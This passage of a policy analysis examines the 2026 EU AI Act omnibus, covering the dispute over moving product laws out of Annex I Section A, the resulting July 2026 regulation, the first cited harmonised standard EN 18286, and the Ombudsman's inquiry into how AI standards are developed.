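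Self-assessment would not return permanently either. The waivers in product law depend on standards that cover all the relevant requirements, so once a product law contained AI requirements, manufacturers would again need standards for them. Until then, they could do without AI standards only because they would have no AI requirements to assess. The missing standards are therefore a good reason to postpone the requirements or adopt common specifications, but they give little reason to expect a quicker solution from sectoral law.

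### The case for keeping Section A

Opponents of the change focused on what would protect people in the meantime. In March 2026, TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* compared the product laws in Section A and found AI-specific requirements in only one of 12 sectors, machinery. Those requirements apply only to machines whose behaviour evolves by itself and to autonomous mobile machines. They would not cover a fixed robot arm with an image recognition model that stops learning before sale.

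Toys are the clearest example, because the new Toy Safety Regulation contains no AI requirements and its recitals refer to the AI Act instead. In an open letter, the hospital federation HOPE (2026) and its co-signatories cited the recital that classifies some toys with AI safety components as high-risk under the Act. If legislators removed toys from Section A, the recitals would refer to requirements that no longer applied directly to toys.

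DIGITALEUROPE replied that TÜV AI.Lab had described the product laws as they stood before the reform, which would add AI requirements to them. This is true, but Section A would disappear before the new requirements took effect. TÜV AI.Lab expected the EU to finish revising the product laws in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and makers to face binding requirements only from the early to mid-2030s. It added that drafting sectoral standards would cause further delay, and concluded that the gap would last five to ten years at best.

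DIGITALEUROPE objected that this timetable assumes ordinary legislation, whereas Parliament wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, which are faster. Delegated acts could shorten the gap considerably, but they would not guarantee that it closes. Parliament's text barred sectoral measures from going beyond the AI Act but, according to TÜV AI.Lab, did not oblige the EU to adopt any sectoral AI requirements.

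There was also no experience with Section B to draw on. ZVEI argued that the model already worked for vehicles and aviation, but in April 2026 the articles of the AI Act that provide for AI requirements in the laws for those sectors did not yet apply. The Commission's November draft proposed that they start to apply when the omnibus did. The draft's wording for aviation only obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts new rules.

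TÜV AI.Lab also overstated its case when it wrote that AI in these sectors would be completely unregulated. As it notes in its own analysis, medical device law contains general requirements for software design, risk management and performance, which AI devices would still have to meet. But patients would lose the AI Act's specific rules, such as those on data governance and human oversight.

Consumer groups and health organisations shared TÜV AI.Lab's concern about gaps. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) called sectoral laws "ill-equipped" for AI risks and warned of harm to patients and children. The consumer organisation had already joined 33 organisations and individuals in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 8 April, which asked legislators to keep Annex I, including Section A. The European doctors' organisation CPME also published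 the letter, as CPME's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A week later, in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts asked legislators to reject the whole omnibus, including the delay.

DIGITALEUROPE reports two other objections. The German trade union confederation DGB feared that people who work alongside machines would lose the AI Act's protection. The Commission's AI Office argued that the Act already deals with overlaps, because Article 8 lets makers include their AI tests and documents in those they prepare under product law. Combining documents saves paperwork but does not help where the two laws define a concept differently. The Commission was also inconsistent, since it had itself proposed the Section B route for medical devices.

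Both sides had a commercial interest. Manufacturers save money by assessing their own products, and DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that testing companies earn money when outside assessment is required. Five TÜV testing companies own TÜV AI.Lab, TIC Council represents the same industry, and assessment bodies were among the signatories of the letter that BEUC published. TÜV AI.Lab's finding about the 12 sectors is easy to check against the laws themselves, so its ownership matters little there. Its estimate of a five- to ten-year gap is a judgement and calls for more caution. Doctors, hospitals and trade unions, which do not sell assessments, reached similar conclusions.

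### The failed talks of April 2026

On 9 April DIGITALEUROPE wrote that economy ministries in six countries, including France, Italy and Poland, were open to merging the two sections or to similar simplification. Germany had proposed giving sectoral rules precedence over the AI Act where the two overlap. But a 17 April note from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, recorded no support for transferring all the Section A laws (Council of the EU, 2026). Cyprus had discussed Parliament's proposal with the other governments on 1 April and then collected written comments.

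Negotiators from Parliament and the Council met on 28 April but failed to reach a compromise. They agreed on the delay, because both institutions had already adopted the same two dates, but had not settled the future of Section A. Virkkunen said she was "very confident" of an agreement on 6 May, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*.

The same bill covered both questions, so the dispute over Section A also held up the delay. If the omnibus did not become law by 2 August 2026, the high-risk requirements would apply to Annex III systems on that date, as originally scheduled, even though the standards were not ready. Makers of hiring and credit-scoring tools would then have to comply without standards because of a dispute about machinery, toys and medical devices.

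## The July 2026 law and the first cited standard

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, nine days after the talks over Section A failed. Parliament had wanted to move twelve product laws to Section B, but the two sides agreed to move only the one on machinery.

They then had to complete the formal steps before the original deadline of 2 August. In a letter of 13 May, the Council promised to approve the agreed text once Parliament had adopted it, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

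### Fixed dates, with or without standards

The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. These were the backstop dates in the Commission's proposal, and legislators dropped the mechanism that could have brought them forward. If the standards are still missing by then, delaying the requirements again would require another amendment to the Act. According to recital 40, the Commission should have measures to support compliance in place "in due time", but recitals are not binding.

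In the recitals, legislators attributed the new dates to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. They did not mention the standards when explaining why they had moved machinery, citing instead possible overlaps between the two laws and "the specific nature of machinery". Negotiators may have had other motives, but the official reasons match the distinction DIGITALEUROPE made in February between the postponement and changes to the substance of the Act.

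### Machinery: sectoral law, horizontal standards

Because machinery is now in Section B, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to an industrial robot. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The additions must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its duties to run a quality management system, keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

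The Section B rules for machinery are stricter than those for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account and has no deadline. For machinery, the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act, and the delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. These obligations address much of TÜV AI.Lab's objection to Parliament's March text, which did not oblige the EU to adopt any sectoral AI requirements.

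A gap could still open if the delegated acts come late, because the AI Act no longer provides a fallback. Machinery would then have only its existing rules on self-learning and autonomous mobile machines. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by two more. To be sure of meeting the August date, the Commission would have to send them the text by early April 2028, and manufacturers will need it much sooner.

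It is also unclear how much of the AI Act fits into a list of health and safety requirements. A robot that recognises people with dark skin less reliably is more likely to injure them, so this bias is a safety problem. Bias that endangers nobody physically would be harder to include. This may matter little for machinery but would matter more if legislators copied the model for other products.

New sectoral requirements normally call for new sectoral standards. Legislators added Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation to cover the wait for these standards. Until the Commission cites standards or adopts common specifications for high-risk AI under machinery law, manufacturers can use the ones cited or adopted under the AI Act. If a robot maker follows JTC 21's risk management standard after the Commission has cited it, authorities must presume that the robot meets the corresponding requirement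 in machinery law.

Machinery will therefore have AI requirements in its own law but, at least at first, will rely on general-purpose standards to meet them. This undermines DIGITALEUROPE's argument that sectoral law would free manufacturers from the problems of the horizontal standards. If JTC 21 is late with a standard on human oversight, robot makers will lack it too. They will still gain a single law to comply with, which was the associations' other main demand and was unrelated to the delay.

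The arrangement in Article 20(10) lasts "until" AI standards or common specifications exist under machinery law, so a single machinery standard on logging might end it for all the other requirements as well. The Commission could avoid this by citing the machinery standards together. The article also does not mention self-assessment, so manufacturers will want confirmation that they can still self-assess under machinery law if they follow the horizontal standards.

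### Relief for the products left in Section A

Eleven product laws remain in Section A, including those on toys, radio equipment and medical devices. Legislators tried to reduce duplication for these products while leaving the requirements in the AI Act.

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which of the Act's duties it will limit and for which AI systems. It may limit a duty only where the product's own law provides equivalent or better protection, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Medical device law already requires risk management, so the Commission could limit some overlapping duties there, but that law has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on data governance. The list of limits may be short, because machinery law, the only product law in which TÜV AI.Lab found AI-specific requirements, is no longer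 in Section A.

The comparison is also between laws. Even if a medical committee wrote an excellent standard on bias in X-ray software, the Commission could not use it to limit the AI Act's data rules unless medical device law itself contained a requirement on bias.

Article 40(2) comes closer to what supporters of sectoral standards wanted. It obliges the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together, including harmonised standards where appropriate. This goes further than M/613, which only allowed sector-specific material. But under recital 21, the new documents should be based on the harmonised standards already cited for the AI Act and for the product law. A joint standard for medical AI would thus combine JTC 21's texts with existing medical standards without replacing them.

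Joint standards must therefore wait for horizontal ones, and Article 40(2) sets no deadline. Even if the Commission had sent its request on the day the law entered into force, the median time of 28.5 months would have put the first joint standards in December 2028, four months after the requirements start to apply to Annex I products. The delay in horizontal standards may have strengthened the demand for sectoral ones, but under this arrangement it also delays the sectoral standards.

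Legislators kept the condition on self-assessment in Article 43(3) that DIGITALEUROPE had criticised. Manufacturers who could otherwise assess their own products can still do so only if standards or common specifications cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. New sentences in the same paragraph confirm that nobody has to use a notified body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The condition remains in the sentence just before them, so it is safer to assume that it still applies, although a manufacturer could argue that the new sentences cancel it.

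However, the condition will affect fewer products. A product no longer counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Some radio equipment makers will therefore keep the self-assessment they would have lost. Legislators also gave existing notified bodies more time. Those that have already shown the necessary independence and expertise may assess high-risk AI under the product laws they work with, and have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

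### A robot, a diagnostic device and a hiring tool

The table compares three products that companies might put on the market for the first time after the new dates.

| | Robot that stops when it recognises a person | Software that finds tumours in scans | Tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the AI requirements** | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts | AI Act, alongside the Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
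| **They apply from** | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| **Standards for meeting them** | JTC 21's standards, until machinery has its own | JTC 21's standards, and joint AI and medical standards when they exist | JTC 21's standards |

The robot's image recognition is a safety component because it protects people. It is high-risk if machinery law also requires an outside assessment. The new definition would exclude it if it only checked weld quality and its failure could not hurt anyone. The robot maker has only one law to follow, but its exact AI duties depend on the delegated acts. The other two companies can read their duties in the AI Act.

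The maker of the tumour software has more rules to reconcile, because both the AI Act and medical device law apply. Legislators combined sectoral and horizontal categories in the list that defines what each notified body may assess. To check this software under both laws, a body would need the category for medical devices and probably also the one for machine learning on images and video. The manufacturer can add the AI Act's quality procedures to the system it already runs under medical device law. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the work required by the two laws.

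Its position could still change, because the Commission's health package would move medical devices to Section B as well. Manufacturers who had prepared for the AI Act would then need something like Article 20(10) to keep using the horizontal standards.

The hiring tool has the earliest compliance date, and its provider has the least help in meeting it. There is no product law to combine with the AI Act, so the provider gains nothing from Article 2(13) or from joint standards under Article 40(2). The tool does not need a notified body, however, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses for which the Act currently involves one. Without standards, the provider has to work out for itself how to test for bias or arrange human oversight, and defend its choices if an authority asks. If the tool falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, meeting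 that law's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Providers have a reason to launch early, because a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. The same exemption applies to the tumour software if it is on the market before August 2028. Providers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies that update their models often may lose the exemption quickly, but others have an incentive to keep an old design unchanged.

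The sectoral provisions of July 2026 therefore help companies that already had the later deadline. Providers of Annex III systems received more time, but the law did not bring standards written for their uses any closer.

### The route of EN 18286

In October 2026, more than three years after its first request, the Commission cited a standard for the AI Act. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, which are the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, mentions measures on risk management, human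 oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

The standard is horizontal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector and as part of a wider set. Its completion is only limited support for the horizontal approach, because quality management is one of the easier subjects to standardise across sectors. A hiring company and a robot maker can both keep records of design decisions and name someone responsible for them. Writing a standard on accuracy or human oversight that is useful to both will be a harder test for JTC 21.

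EN 18286 also does little to restore self-assessment, because it covers quality management, which falls under Article 17, and the condition in Article 43(3) concerns Articles 8 to 15. A lift manufacturer that follows the standard fully would still lack the standards it needs on risk management, data and most other subjects.

Public enquiry on the draft opened on 30 October 2025 and closed on 22 January 2026. The national bodies could comment, as could 17 partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The draft failed, but JTC 21 revised it and the new version passed a vote in June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. The process took about eleven and a half months from the opening of the enquiry to citation.

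The other drafts were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. If one went to enquiry on 18 December 2026 and took as long as EN 18286, the Commission would cite it on 2 December 2027, the day the requirements start to apply to hiring tools. For Annex I products, a draft on the same schedule would have to go to enquiry by mid-August 2027 to be cited by the day the requirements start to apply. Drafts that pass their first enquiry could move faster, especially if CEN and CENELEC use the option they created in October 2025 to skip the formal vote.

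Citation on the last possible day would not help companies much, though. If implementing a standard takes 12 months, as companies told Kilian and colleagues, providers of hiring tools needed the standards by 2 December 2026, and had only EN 18286. They can start from the drafts, but may have to redo some of the work. Legislators also left the Commission the power to adopt common specifications.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

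While JTC 21 was revising the quality management draft, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was examining how the Commission supervised the work. Her office investigates complaints about maladministration in EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained to her office on 16 July 2025, a week after signing the open letter blaming industry for the late standards.

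To find out who employed JTC 21's experts and what they had said in meetings, the group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission's digital department answered in August 2025 that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. Yet in its reply to the inquiry, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that its staff took part in plenary and working group meetings. The group also wanted consultants on the committee to disclose their clients.

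The Commission defended itself by arguing that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus and that the Commission controls the result. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and member states and Parliament can formally object after the Commission has cited a standard. These checks can catch a standard that falls short of the Act, but the public cannot learn from them which companies argued for a weaker text or whether anyone delayed the work.

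Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, thought the Commission had explained its supervision well but had left questions about transparency unanswered. She pointed out in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas and minutes.

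Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviewing their work. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and published that request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

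Public minutes would make it easier to test the claim that companies slowed the standards. They would matter just as much for sectoral standards, because CEN and CENELEC committees also write standards for machinery and medical devices. Moving AI work to those committees would not by itself make it more open.
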